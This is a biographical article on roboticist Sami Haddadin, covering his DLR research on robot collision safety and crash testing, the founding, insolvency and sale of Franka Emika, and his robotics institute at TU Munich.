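# Sami Haddadin: career in robotics from DLR to TU Munich and MBZUAI

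## Education and research on safe robots at DLR, 1999 to 2013

Sami Haddadin, born in 1980, is a German electrical engineer and computer scientist who builds robots that sense touch and can work beside people. In his early research, he studied how badly a robot arm can hurt a person and how fast it can detect contact and give way. He did most of that work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), whose Institute of Robotics and Mechatronics is in Oberpfaffenhofen near Munich. He later held a chair in Hannover, co-founded the robot maker Franka Emika, directed a robotics institute at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and moved to the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. The dates in the table come from *Professor Dr Sami Haddadin*, his member profile at Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences.

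| Years | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2013 | Research associate, group leader, scientific coordinator | DLR, Oberpfaffenhofen |
| 2010–2013 | Lecturer | TUM |
| 2011 | Guest fellow | Stanford University |
| 2011–2013 | Guest fellow and scientific advisor | Willow Garage, California |
| 2014–2018 | Professor | Leibniz University Hannover |
| 2016 | Founder | Franka Emika, Munich |
| 2018–2025 | Chair of Robotics and Systems Intelligence, founding director of the robotics institute | TUM |
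| Since 2025 | Vice-President for Research, Professor of Robotics | MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi |

### Studies and doctorate

Haddadin was thinking of studying medicine when he saw a small, humanlike robot hand at the Hannover trade fair in 1999. According to TUM's alumni portrait *Sami Haddadin* (2017), he guessed that anyone who built such a hand had to understand people very well first. He studied electrical engineering at Leibniz University Hannover from 1999 to 2001, then spent a year as an exchange student at the University of Oulu in Finland. From 2001 to 2006 he also studied computer science, with a minor in medical computing, at the distance university in Hagen.

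He was in Munich from 2002. He finished his electrical engineering degree at TUM in 2005 and added an honours degree in technology management (2005 to 2008) from a centre that TUM runs jointly with LMU Munich. Sources differ on the dates of his TUM computer science degree. Leopoldina gives 2006 to 2011, while TUM lists a master's in 2009.

Haddadin started at DLR in 2005 and worked there while writing his dissertation for RWTH Aachen University from 2006 to 2011, although some short biographies say he joined DLR after his doctorate. DLR's catalogue entry for the 325-page thesis, Haddadin's *Towards Safe Robots* (2011), lists him at a DLR address. The subtitle, *Approaching Asimov's 1st Law*, refers to the science-fiction rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Before starting the doctorate, Haddadin had simulated blunt collisions with a DLR arm for a 2005 thesis at TUM and DLR and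 found no significant injury at 1 metre per second.

### Why robots stood behind fences

The controller of a conventional industrial robot compares each joint's position with its target and raises the motor torque until the two match. If a person blocks the arm, the joint cannot reach its target, so the controller keeps raising the torque. Because the arm is heavy and the robot does not measure contact force, the sensible precaution is to fence it off from people.

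DLR's engineers changed both the robot arm and its control. *The DLR lightweight robot* (Albu-Schäffer, Haddadin and colleagues, 2007) describes an arm with a torque sensor in every joint. Torque control means steering the robot by the turning force in each joint, not only by its position. For example, the controller can supply just enough torque to cancel gravity, so the arm holds itself up but yields when pushed by hand. The third version, the Lightweight Robot III, had seven joints and a reach of 1.1 metres, weighed 14 kg and could carry about its own weight. It could switch from position control to torque control within one control cycle, which lasted a millisecond.

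Gerd Hirzinger, who headed the institute, and his colleagues presented this arm in 2002, three years before Haddadin was hired. TUM credits Haddadin with a major role in developing the technology, which DLR passed on to the robot maker KUKA, where it became the LBR iiwa arm. Judging by the publications, he worked mostly on what happens when the arm touches someone.

### Crash tests with robots

Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2007), in *Safety Evaluation of Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Crash-Testing*, tested how much safer a light, yielding arm might be. They ran the tests at the crash-test centre of ADAC, the German automobile club, and studied only blunt frontal impacts. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009) give a fuller account in *Requirements for Safe Robots*. The arm, carrying a 1 kg impactor with force and acceleration sensors, struck a standard frontal crash-test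 dummy at commanded speeds of 0.2, 0.7, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 metres per second, while ADAC recorded the loads on the head, neck and chest.

For the head, car engineers use the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which condenses the head's acceleration over time into one number:

HIC = max over t₁, t₂ of (t₂ − t₁) · [ 1/(t₂ − t₁) · ∫ a(t) dt ]^2.5

Here a(t) is the acceleration in multiples of gravity, the integral runs from t₁ to t₂ in seconds, and the maximum selects the interval of the impact with the highest score, at most 36 milliseconds long in the variant plotted at DLR. Because of the exponent, doubling the acceleration over the same time multiplies the score by 5.7. The exponent also magnifies errors in units. Two influential robotics papers of 2004 mistakenly used acceleration in metres per second squared, which inflates the result about 300-fold, and Haddadin's group published the correction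 in 2007.

With the right units, every index for head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of the green band that Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, uses for its best rating. The scores were low mainly because robots with gears seldom reach the speed at which car crash tests usually begin, around 10 metres per second.

More surprising was how little the robot's weight mattered. The team compared the DLR arm with three KUKA industrial robots of 54, 235 and 2,350 kg, this time striking a cheaper replica of the dummy's head. At up to 2 metres per second the estimated probability of a serious head injury stayed at or below about 0.15%. The largest robot scored 135 at 2.9 metres per second and 246 at 3.7, still in the green band. A simple model of two masses with a spring between them explains why. If the robot has effective mass M_R, the head has mass M_H, the contact has stiffness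 k and the closing speed is v, the peak force is

F = v · √k · √( M_R M_H / (M_R + M_H) )

As M_R grows, the last factor approaches √M_H, which does not depend on the robot's mass. An effective mass of 17 kg produces 90% of the force that an infinitely heavy robot would. Being hit by a very heavy robot at 2 metres per second is therefore much like running into a wall at that speed, which is painful but rarely fatal.

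Haddadin and colleagues then tested the DLR arm on a volunteer with the collision response switched off. The arm struck the chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to 2.7 metres per second and the head at up to 1.5, without injuring the volunteer. The article describes this as "the ultimate proof" of low risk, which is too strong a claim for a test on one person.

The tests also counted against a popular proposal from other groups to protect people with softer joints, which separate the motor's inertia from that of the moving link. In the DLR arm, the two were already separate during a hard blow to the head, because the blow is over in 6 to 10 milliseconds, before the joint torque has risen much. Simulations with even softer joints left the HIC unchanged at 28.8, but soft padding on the arm did help.

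### What a low HIC leaves out

The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) was designed to identify life-threatening head injuries, and a collision that breaks facial bones can have a very low HIC score. In worst-case simulations by the same group, a heavy robot could fracture most facial bones at 0.5 to 1.0 metres per second, though the forehead withstood impacts at about 2 metres per second.

Clamping is the larger gap, because a head trapped against a wall can hardly accelerate even as the force on it rises, so measuring acceleration is of little use. Robot mass is nearly irrelevant in a free impact but decisive when the head is clamped. The table gives the clamping forces that Haddadin and colleagues simulated for an impact at 2 metres per second.

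| Robot | Weight | Upper jaw | Forehead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLR Lightweight Robot III | 14 kg | 1.2 kN, fracture | 3.5 kN, no fracture |
| KUKA KR3 | 54 kg | 2.2 kN, fracture | 6.9 kN, fracture |
| KUKA KR6 | 235 kg | 5.1 kN, fracture | 16.3 kN, fracture |
| KUKA KR500 | 2,350 kg | 23.6 kN, fracture | 86.3 kN, fracture |

At 1 metre per second, the DLR arm stayed below the fracture limit even for the jaw. But a light arm can still be dangerous if it clamps someone. As the elbow straightens, the joints gain leverage and the force the arm could exert at its tip grows, in theory without limit, while the tip moves slowly. A rigid arm at full torque could break a trapped jaw within 27 cm of full stretch. An alarm set at 10% of maximum joint torque cut that danger zone to about 2 cm. Clamping caused most robot injuries, according to figures from the American car workers' union cited in the article.

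For a related reason, HIC does not measure the danger of sharp tools. A blade concentrates a small force on a tiny area and can enter soft tissue without accelerating the head.

Haddadin and colleagues used these results to argue that the 2006 version of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, was needlessly strict for blunt contact. The standard allowed people and robots to share a space only if the robot moved no faster than 0.25 metres per second, or kept below 80 watts of power or 150 newtons of force. The researchers' data support their argument for a light arm and an unclamped person, but they conceded in the same article that some tools would require limits lower than the standard's. In a follow-up, *The "DLR Crash Report"*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues proposed common crash-test procedures so that different robots could be compared.

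### Speed limits from injury data

A single speed limit for every robot makes little sense if the danger depends on mass, speed and shape together. In *On Making Robots Understand Safety* (2012), Sami Haddadin, his brother and later business partner Simon, and colleagues replaced it with a limit that changes as the robot moves.

The team described injury in medical terms and related it to the mass behind the contact, the impact speed and the shape of the striking surface. For each shape, this gives a curve of the highest speed that keeps injury below a chosen level, which falls as the mass increases. While the robot runs, a supervising program calculates the effective mass at the point that might hit someone, in the direction of travel, and slows the arm if the planned motion is faster than the curve allows. Effective mass changes with the arm's posture and differs from the arm's listed weight.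 In the ADAC head tests, the 14 kg arm had an effective mass of only about 4 kg.

Unlike a fixed limit of 0.25 metres per second, the method lets a robot move faster when contact would be blunt and light than when it would be sharp or heavy. Someone must still decide how much injury is acceptable, and the tissue data must fit the person. Haddadin's group had warned in 2009 that the bone data it used did not apply to children or the elderly.

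### Detecting a collision from the joints

Speed limits reduce the harm from the first impact, but to stop the arm from continuing to push, its controller has to detect the contact, preferably anywhere on the arm and without covering it in sensors. Haddadin is closely associated with the standard method, but Alessandro De Luca and Raffaella Mattone in Rome proposed its core idea, observing the robot's momentum, in 2004 and 2005. They started from the detection of faults in robot motors, since a collision looks like a motor producing torque that nobody commanded. *Collision Detection and Safe Reaction with the DLR-III Lightweight Manipulator Arm* (2006) applied the idea to DLR's robot. Haddadin was the third of its four authors, after De Luca and Albu-Schäffer.

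The derivation starts from the equation of motion, here with friction left out:

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) = τ + τ_ext

The vector q holds the joint angles, with one dot for velocity and two dots for acceleration. M(q) is the inertia matrix, the C term collects the forces that arise from motion, g(q) is gravity, and τ is the torque that the joint sensors measure. The unknown is τ_ext, the torque from an outside contact. Solving for it directly requires the acceleration q̈, and differentiating measured positions twice produces mostly noise.

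The way around is the generalized momentum, p = M(q)q̇, which needs only positions and velocities. Its rate of change follows from the equation of motion and the identity Ṁ = C + Cᵀ:

ṗ = τ + τ_ext + Cᵀq̇ − g(q)

Everything on the right except τ_ext is measured or comes from the robot model. So the software predicts the rate of change with its current estimate r in place of the unknown:

ṗ_pred = τ + r + Cᵀq̇ − g(q)

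It then corrects r in proportion to the prediction error, ṙ = K(ṗ − ṗ_pred). Subtract the two lines above and nearly everything cancels:

ṙ = K(τ_ext − r)

The estimate for each joint thus follows the true contact torque at a rate set by the gain K. In practice, the program integrates this relation over time, so it doesn't have to compute ṗ either.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose K is 50 per second and a contact suddenly loads one joint with 10 newton metres. The estimate is then r(t) = 10(1 − e^(−50t)). If the alarm is set at 2 newton metres, the estimate reaches it when e^(−50t) = 0.8, about 4.5 milliseconds after the touch. A larger K would detect the contact sooner but would let through more sensor noise, which causes false alarms.

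*Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017) later surveyed the whole family of methods and rated the momentum observer best. Tracking the robot's total energy is simpler, but it misses a push against an arm at rest, because no power flows until something moves. The momentum signal works at standstill and also shows where the contact is. A push on the fourth link loads joints one to four but not those further out, so the last joint with a signal identifies the link. Engineers set the alarm threshold by running the robot without contact, recording the largest false signal and adding a margin, so a gentle touch can go undetected. The survey lists the KUKA LBR iiwa, Franka Emika's arm and ABB's YuMi among commercial robots that use the methods. DLR has kept extending them, and *Collision Detection, Identification, and Localization on the DLR SARA Robot* (Iskandar, Eiberger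 and colleagues, 2021) does so for a newer arm.

In tests at ADAC, even ideally fast collision detection did not lower the injury scores for hard blows to the head, because the motors could not take the energy out of the robot arm in time. Softer parts of the body leave more time to react. In *Collision Detection and Reaction*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2008) had the robot arm strike a standing person's chest at 0.7 metres per second. The robot detected the collision after about 14 milliseconds, the force stayed below roughly 75 newtons, half the ISO limit, and contact ended within a tenth of a second. When the robot hit a person's outstretched arm at 1.5 metres per second, detection did not prevent the first peak in force but stopped the pushing that followed.

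The same experiments compared ways for the robot to react to a push. Stopping immediately or moving away from the push reduced the force fastest. Letting the arm go limp under gravity compensation took longer but felt more pleasant, and the team recommended moving away first and then going limp. For lighter, deliberate touches, the team let the push slow the robot's internal clock, so that the arm paused or backed up along its planned path and resumed when the person let go.

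### Neural control, visits abroad and the Giralt award

In 2012, Leigh Hochberg, John Donoghue and colleagues published a study in *Nature* in which two people with tetraplegia, paralysis of all four limbs, used neural signals alone to make a robot arm reach and grasp. An implanted sensor recorded activity in the motor cortex, and software decoded it into movement commands. One participant used DLR's lightweight arm to lift a bottle of coffee and drink from it. TUM's page *Prof. Dr. Sami Haddadin* lists the paper among his key publications, but he was the seventh of eleven authors. DLR contributed the robot, and the American members of the team contributed the implant and the decoding.

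Haddadin was a guest fellow at Stanford University in 2011. From 2011 to 2013 he was a guest fellow and scientific advisor at Willow Garage, the company in Menlo Park, California, that developed the widely used Robot Operating System. In 2012 he received the Georges Giralt PhD Award, a European prize for doctoral work in robotics.

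## The Hannover chair and Franka Emika, 2014 to 2023

In 2014 Haddadin returned to Leibniz University Hannover, where he had begun his studies, as a full professor and director of its Institute of Automatic Control. Automatic control is the engineering of machines that measure and correct their own behaviour, such as the torque-controlled arms he had worked with at DLR. He held the chair until he moved to TUM in 2018. During the same years, he and two former DLR colleagues developed their research into a commercial robot arm, Panda, through three successive companies.

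### The institute and the roboterfabrik

In *My colleague, the machine*, a Helmholtz interview from his time in Hannover, Haddadin said that people and robots already worked together in some fields, but not in the way one would wish. He wanted them "to act and work together, in short, to co-exist".

In 2015 Haddadin received two awards for early-career researchers. One was Germany's Alfried Krupp Prize for Young Professors, and the other came from the Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE, the international association of electrical engineers. In 2017 he turned down associate professorships at Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

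The institute also ran a training programme called roboterfabrik ("robot factory"), which the Hannover region helped fund. According to Land der Ideen's *robot factory*, school pupils, trainees and students learn to program and operate collaborative robots, which are built to share a workspace with people. A flyer by Torsten Lilge, who worked at the institute, describes the tutors as role models for their group and states that they must complete their own training before supervising anyone.

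*Roboterfabrik* presented the programme as a pilot for a wider network of schools, universities and companies. Its nine authors, including Haddadin and Johannsmeier, came from the university and from Franka Emika, the company that made Panda. By 2017, schools and vocational schools in Lower Saxony were already using the company's robots in class, so the teaching also introduced future engineers and technicians to a product that Haddadin had helped to create.

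### Three companies and their managers

Haddadin's partners were his younger brother Simon, a physician who did research at DLR from 2010 to 2013, and Sven Parusel, a computer scientist who had worked with Sami Haddadin there from 2009. All three published their CVs when they competed for the German Future Prize (Deutscher Zukunftspreis), the Federal President's award for technology and innovation. The table follows those CVs, which appear in Deutscher Zukunftspreis' *Human-centered robotic assistants for a brighter future*. The one exception is Sami Haddadin's role as founder of Franka Emika, which comes from Leopoldina.

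| Company | Sami Haddadin | Simon Haddadin | Sven Parusel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kastanienbaum GmbH, founded 2012 | Founder and CEO, 2012–2014 | Co-founder | Chief technology officer from 2012 |
| KBee AG, founded 2014 | Founder and CEO, 2014–2016 | No post listed | Chief engineer, 2014–2016 |
| Franka Emika GmbH, founded 2016 | Founder, no management post listed | Co-founder and CEO from 2016 | Chief engineer from 2016 |

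Sami Haddadin ran the two earlier companies, the second while he was a professor in Hannover. Simon Haddadin headed Franka Emika from its founding. By August 2023, Patrick Pfaff was speaking for the company as managing director.

Public money supported the work from early on. Kastanienbaum was a DLR spin-off funded by Helmholtz Enterprise, a programme of the Helmholtz Association, to which DLR belongs. Another Helmholtz fund supported RACE-Lab (Robot Application Creator), a project on robot skills that could pass safety certification. From 2016 Simon Haddadin led a project with the Bavarian economics ministry on standardised "robot apps" for the new arm.

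### The Panda arm

Franka Emika presented Panda at the Hannover trade fair in 2017 and began delivering it to researchers and industry late that summer. The arm has seven joints, each with a torque sensor, and can carry 3 kg. Its successor, the Franka Research 3, has the same layout and payload.

A robot arm needs six joints to put its hand at any position and angle within its reach. This arm's seventh joint lets the elbow swing out of the way while the hand stays still, as a person can move an elbow with the palm flat on a table. The founders promoted the arm as affordable, although their prize documents give no price.

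Panda was meant for people who had never programmed a robot. The motors cancel the arm's weight, so a user can guide it by hand through a movement, which the robot records. The user then assembles the task on a screen from apps, small program modules for steps such as gripping or pressing. Hannover Messe's *Robonatives are the future* (2017) reported that a user without specialist knowledge could teach the arm a new task within minutes.

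The prize documents also describe a robot that can apply what it has learned to other problems. A user can reuse an app for a new task if only its settings need to change, such as where the robot starts, how hard it presses and what counts as finished. A recorded path alone would not be enough, because it fails when the parts are moved.

### Inserting a plug

Pushing a plug into a socket shows what the force measurement adds. Suppose the socket sits 1 mm to the side of where the program expects it. A robot under pure position control keeps driving towards the programmed point. If the arm and its controller behave like a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per millimetre, it pushes sideways with 100 newtons, enough to bend a pin. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

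A torque-controlled arm can imitate a much softer spring. The controller calculates the force that the hand should exert as

F = K(x_d − x) − Dẋ

where x_d is the target position, x the actual position, ẋ the velocity, K the chosen stiffness and D a damping term that prevents the arm from bouncing. With K set to 0.5 newtons per millimetre in the sideways direction, the same 1 mm error produces half a newton. The software can choose a different stiffness for each direction, so the arm can be soft sideways and firm along the axis of the plug.

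To produce this force, the controller has to convert it into joint torques:

τ = J(q)ᵀF

The matrix J(q), called the Jacobian, describes how joint movements move the hand in the arm's current posture. The motors supply these torques in addition to those that hold the arm up against gravity. The robot can use the same relation in reverse to estimate the force on its hand from the torque sensors. For instance, a force of 5 newtons acting half a metre from a joint's axis produces a torque of 2.5 newton metres at that joint.

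An insertion program could then work as follows:

1. The arm lowers the plug until it measures a resistance of 3 newtons. The plug is now touching the face of the socket, so the program does not need to know the exact height in advance.
2. It keeps pressing with 3 newtons and slides the plug outwards in a small spiral. If the plug drops in whenever it comes within 0.1 mm of the right place, the turns of the spiral can be 0.2 mm apart. Searching a circle 1 mm in radius then takes a path of about 16 mm, or 1.6 seconds at 10 mm per second.
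3. When the plug slips forward and the resistance falls, the arm stops searching and pushes harder. Because it is still soft sideways, the walls of the socket can centre the plug.
4. If the resistance rises sharply at the expected depth, the plug is in. If it rises earlier, the plug has jammed, and the arm pulls back and tries again.

A position-controlled robot can do the same job if a fixture holds every socket in place to within a tenth of a millimetre. Such fixtures cost money and fit only one product, so they pay off in long production runs. Force sensing is most useful to a small manufacturer whose parts change often, and the founders named small and medium-sized businesses among their intended customers.

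### Why laboratories adopted it

Researchers want access to a robot's controller, which makers of factory robots usually keep closed. According to Sacra, an investment research firm, the Franka Research 3 lets users command position, velocity and torque directly, 1,000 times a second. At that rate, the plug in the example above moves a hundredth of a millimetre between commands. A laboratory can therefore replace the manufacturer's control method with its own and test it as the robot touches real objects.

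The founders planned from the start for Panda to be a reference platform for research. A common robot became more valuable when laboratories began to train AI models on recordings of robot movements. Sacra's *Franka Installed Base Fuels Research* gives the example of DROID, a dataset of 76,000 recorded movements that used one standard Panda setup across hundreds of scenes and tasks. Because they all used the same arm, researchers could combine their recordings without first reconciling different joints and sensors. Open X-Embodiment, a larger collection covering 22 types of robot, also includes Franka arms.

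In *Ready for shipment*, the manufacturer, Franka Robotics, lists MIT, Stanford, ETH Zurich, the Max Planck Institute and the chip maker Nvidia among the arm's users. The datasets are independent evidence that the arm became standard equipment in robot learning.

### The German Future Prize

On 29 November 2017 Federal President Frank-Walter Steinmeier presented the German Future Prize to Sami Haddadin, Simon Haddadin and Sven Parusel in Berlin. They shared 250,000 euros for their project, "Human-centered robotic assistants for a brighter future". The award recognised an inexpensive, flexible robot that people could operate intuitively and work beside without a fence. According to TUM's *German President honours international robot expert Sami Haddadin*, the jury considers how innovative a project is and whether it can lead to lasting jobs.

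The engineering academy acatech, the German Rectors' Conference (which represents Germany's universities) and the German Patent and Trade Mark Office had all proposed the project for the German Future Prize. The Rectors' Conference's *German Future Prize 2017* (2017) says the conference nominated Haddadin's team at the start of that year. The patent office's president, Cornelia Rudloff-Schäffer, was also on the prize's board of trustees, according to the office's announcement (DPMA, 2017).

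The institutes and companies behind the project wrote part of the prize documents themselves. They compared Panda's importance for robotics to that of the personal computer and described projects still in development, including an arm prosthesis with a sense of touch and a robot to help elderly people at home.

The founders expected 25 million such assistants to enter use worldwide over the next decade and hoped for a long-run market share of 10 to 20%. Their plant in Durach, in the Allgäu region of Bavaria, was designed to build 300 arms a week. At that rate, it would have taken about 160 years to make a tenth of the 25 million, so the forecast depended on the further factories the founders were planning abroad.

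Rise of AI's conference biography *Dr. Simon Haddadin* credits him with making Franka Emika the only German company on the cover of *TIME* magazine's "Best Inventions 2018" and mentions a Manager of the Year award from the trade paper *Markt&Technik*.

### The insolvency of 2023

On 25 August 2023, at the management's request, the Munich Local Court placed Franka Emika under preliminary insolvency administration and appointed the restructuring lawyer Matthias Hofmann as administrator. Under German law, a preliminary administrator protects the company's assets and can look for a buyer before full proceedings begin. State insolvency benefits covered the wages of more than 100 employees until the end of October.

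In its statement of 31 August, Franka Emika (2023) blamed "irreconcilable differences at the shareholder level". The company said it had talked to several potential investors in the preceding months, but disagreements among shareholders had prevented a deal. It did not say in the statement who disagreed or about what. In *Agile Robots acquires Franka Emika*, an article for the news site Munich Startup, Maximilian Feigl (2023) put the failure to secure follow-up financing first and cited a trade magazine for the shareholder dispute behind it.

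The two accounts are consistent, since the company needed new money and its owners could not agree on how to get it. Pfaff, the managing director, said the order books were full and more than half of the orders now came from industry. But he also said a new investor would allow the company to "achieve a positive cash flow", which implies that it was still spending more than it earned. The workforce had not grown much since 2017, when the founders reported more than 80 employees in Munich and about 40 at the production site.

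Feigl also reported, citing the newspaper *Handelsblatt*, that Franka Emika had sold the rights to about 700 patents only weeks before it filed for insolvency. Hofmann was trying to reverse the sale, and shareholders had obtained preliminary injunctions against it. Feigl added that Munich public prosecutors were investigating the company on suspicion of subsidy fraud, over an allegation that employees had worked full-time while the company received public benefits for reduced working hours. Feigl named no individual in connection with the investigation. Neither Feigl's article nor the company's statement holds Sami Haddadin responsible for the insolvency.

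### The sale to Agile Robots

Three bidders competed for the company, whose patents were a particular attraction. Agile Robots, a Munich company that was itself spun off from DLR in 2018, won. Its founder, Zhaopeng Chen, had developed robot hands at DLR. The other bidders were Neura Robotics, a robot maker from Metzingen in south-west Germany, and the Schoeller investment company of the Munich brothers Christoph and Martin Schoeller.

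The creditors' committee approved the deal, and Agile Robots (2023) announced it on 2 November without disclosing the price. The company said it would keep the roughly 100 employees and invest in Bavaria. Press reports differ on what it paid. Automation Expo's *Franka Emika robotics company sold to competitor Agile Robots* repeats *Handelsblatt*'s figure of 28.5 million euros, while Feigl cites 33 million from *Business Insider*.

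Full insolvency proceedings opened in November, as Feigl (2023) reported a month later in *These Munich startups have gone into insolvency*. Automation Expo also wrote that Hofmann had kept the company out of regular bankruptcy, but that was true at most of the business and its jobs.

The Schoeller brothers had warned the economics ministry in Berlin against the sale, arguing that institutions in China controlled Agile Robots. As rival bidders they had an interest in saying so, but the argument had some basis. One investor was Foxconn Industrial Internet, based in Shenzhen, and *Business Insider* reported that five of the seven board members were entrepreneurs or investment managers from Shanghai and Beijing. Foxconn, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the founders together held a majority of the shares.

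### Franka Robotics since the sale

Franka Emika changed its name to Franka Robotics GmbH on 20 November 2023. Özlem Odeh wrote for the company, in *Franka Emika renames to Franka Robotics GmbH following the acquisition*, that Agile Robots planned to integrate Franka into the group. Agile Robots restarted production at its plant in Kaufbeuren, also in Bavaria, and customers were receiving robots again by March 2024. Parusel had stayed on as senior vice president for academia and research. The company later celebrated its 1,000th Franka Research 3, a small number compared with the 300 arms a week originally planned.

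The business has since moved closer to AI research. At the Automatica trade fair in Munich in 2025, it showed two prototypes, the two-armed FR3 Duo and a mobile version. According to Robotics & Automation News (2025), they are meant to cover the whole course of an experiment, in which a person steers the robot by remote control, the robot records the data, and a model trained on such data then controls the robot. The mobile version has seven cameras and two laser scanners in addition to the 14 torque sensors in its arms. The company also demonstrated a Franka Research 3 at the fair running GR00T N1.5, an Nvidia AI model for robots.

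In its February 2026 brochure, Franka Robotics (2026) presents the Franka Research 3 as the reference platform for AI and robotics research. On its 2026 website, the company lists this arm and Agile Robots' Diana 7 as its robot products, but no longer lists the Franka Production 3, the factory model it was still promoting at the time of the insolvency.

Franka Robotics was still part of the Agile Robots group in November 2026, when its parent raised 500 million dollars from SoftBank, Nvidia and others at a valuation of 8.5 billion. According to *Milliardenbewertung*, a report by the news agency dpa in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, the group had more than 3,500 employees and had begun series production of a humanoid robot.

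## Building the robotics institute at TU Munich and advising on AI policy, 2018 to 2025

In April 2018 Haddadin took up a chair at TUM and became founding director of a research centre there, the Munich School of Robotics and Machine Intelligence (MSRM). He led it for almost seven years. Over the same period he sat on AI advisory bodies for the European Commission, the German parliament and the Bavarian government.

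### The appointment and the chair

TUM's president, Wolfgang Herrmann, initiated Haddadin's appointment, and the university created a new professorship for it. When TUM announced the move in 2017, Herrmann said Haddadin had a key role in the university's overall strategy. *Munich School of Robotics and Machine Intelligence* (2019), an article in TUM's own research magazine, Faszination Forschung, called winning him against Stanford and MIT a major coup.

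Haddadin's chair of robotics and systems intelligence was in electrical and computer engineering, and he also joined the informatics department. His research there combined robotics, AI and neuroscience. According to TUM, the machines he developed include robot arms, humanoid robots, drones, prostheses and exoskeletons.

The human body was the model for much of this work. Haddadin told the magazine that he wanted to find the basic principles of human intelligence, such as how a hand reaches for an object, and that he used robots to test ideas about them. If a robot built on such a principle performed nearly as well as a person, he took that as at least an indication that the principle was right. It isn't proof, because a robot may succeed by a method that no human uses.

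### From MSRM to MIRMI

TUM has given both 2017 and April 2018 as the founding date of MSRM. The centre moved into the former buildings of a paper technology institute in Munich's Schwabing district. It was meant to connect professors from many departments, including computer scientists, mechanical engineers and physicians. An industrial advisory board included managers from Siemens, BMW, IBM and Airbus. Research followed three themes, which the centre called the future of health, work and mobility.

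The centre still used the name MSRM in June 2021 and later became the Munich Institute of Robotics and Machine Intelligence (MIRMI). In 2019, 54 professors at TUM worked on topics related to robotics. By July 2026 the institute's network included nearly 80, according to TUM (2026). The first figure covers the whole university and the second covers the network, so the difference is only a rough measure of growth.

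The institute's total budget is less clear. The magazine reported 280 million euros in Bavarian government funding up to 2023, but that money was for a competence network in machine intelligence, not for MSRM alone.

Two organisations with ties to Haddadin have called MIRMI Europe's largest institute of its kind: MBZUAI, his current employer, and Falling Walls, a Berlin science organisation for which he chaired a jury in 2023. Neither says how it measured size. An institute that counts professors from across a university will look larger than one that counts only its own staff.

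MBZUAI also cites a first place in robotics on CSRankings, a website that ranks universities by their papers at selected conferences. MIRMI counted 58 of its own publications at IROS 2024, one of the two main robotics conferences, and said that no other institution had nearly as many.

### GARMI, a robot for older people

Geriatronics, the institute's term for using robotics and AI to help older people, was one of its first large projects. TUM based it in Garmisch-Partenkirchen, an Alpine town whose residents are older on average than the German population. The project's main machine is GARMI, a mobile robot with two arms that is meant to fetch things, help with exercises and let a doctor examine patients remotely.

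In a December 2018 presentation, TUM set the goal of creating "market-ready products" and planned to build GARMI on a Franka Emika platform (TUM, 2018). Haddadin therefore directed an institute that used technology from a company he partly owned. In a note on his TUM biography, he disclosed the shareholding and the possible conflict of interest, and said he had agreed on a procedure with the university for funded projects. The note did not give the size of his share or describe the procedure.

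By May 2024 the team could combine skills that it had previously shown one at a time. TUM's *GARMI care robot becomes a universal assistant* (2024) describes several tests. To pick up a cup, the robot photographs it from one side, and a neural network fills in the part the camera cannot see. The software then chooses where to place the hand, and gets this right nine times out of ten. That rate is good for a laboratory but low for a care home. If clearing a breakfast table took five grasps, each with an independent 90% chance of success, all five would succeed only 59% of the time.

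In a second test, researchers drew circles, squares and triangles on a tablet, and GARMI copied them onto a screen in another room. The drawings were best when the robot used its own camera to guide the pen. The team wanted to use this result in remote examinations, where a robot has to place an ultrasound probe precisely.

GARMI used ChatGPT to translate each spoken request into one of 15 to 20 fixed commands, such as "Start rehab". A short list helps with safety because a misunderstood request can trigger the wrong action, but not one that the engineers never programmed.

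During rehabilitation exercises, cameras on the robot film the patient's face. If its software classifies an expression as pain, the robot stops the exercise and goes into standby, according to *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), a study that used GARMI as a test case for auditing machine-learning systems. This safeguard fails if the software misses the expression, so the robot's sense of touch is an important backup.

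TUM also stated that the arm stops within a millisecond if someone bumps into it. A millisecond is one control cycle, the time in which the robot can begin to react. To stop that quickly from 1 metre per second, the arm would have to decelerate at about 100 times gravity. In the DLR tests described earlier, detection alone took about 14 milliseconds.

The engineers first tested encounters between GARMI and people in a simulation, where the robot slowed down when someone came close and sped up again when the person moved away. This matters because GARMI could in theory drive at 20 km/h.

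According to MIRMI's *Robot assistant GARMI*, GARMI can assist a person for a whole day in its test apartment, from getting out of bed to telephoning relatives. The team planned to move on to unfamiliar rooms, where door handles and cupboard heights might be different, together with nursing staff from the Catholic charity Caritas.

MIRMI also surveyed 250 people at a robotics exhibition in Munich's Pinakothek der Moderne, where GARMI was on show. Respondents aged 51 and over reacted positively to the tasks GARMI might do for them. But visitors to a robotics exhibition are probably more open to robots than most people who need care.

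The project has not yet produced the market-ready robot planned in 2018. In *The most frequently asked questions about Geriatronics and GARMI*, MIRMI described GARMI as a one-off that was not for sale. The institute aimed to have it ready for nursing care in six to ten years and expected use in private homes to take much longer. It said the robot should support nurses, not replace them, and attributed the slow pace to its emphasis on basic research and safety.

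Work on the Garmi robot continued after Haddadin left. In January 2026, TUM's *Researchers present new Garmi* (2026) introduced a redesigned version, which Alexander König's team developed with the university's design institute. Unlike the original, which was a general research platform, it is specifically for care. Its arms sit on a lifting column, so it can reach the floor and high shelves, and the designers dressed it in loden, a woollen cloth from the Alps, to make it seem familiar. It can interpret a request, plan the steps and bring someone a drink. The next step is to make it safe for care homes and private homes.

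### KI.Fabrik, a factory that learns

The second flagship project, KI.Fabrik ("AI factory"), applied robot learning to manufacturing. It began on 23 June 2021 as a ten-year initiative. According to TUM's *Lighthouse initiative KI.FABRIK*, it aimed to develop a first factory of this kind in Bavaria and put it into operation by 2030. The first prototype was supposed to make different products that combine mechanics and electronics, using modules that workers could rearrange.

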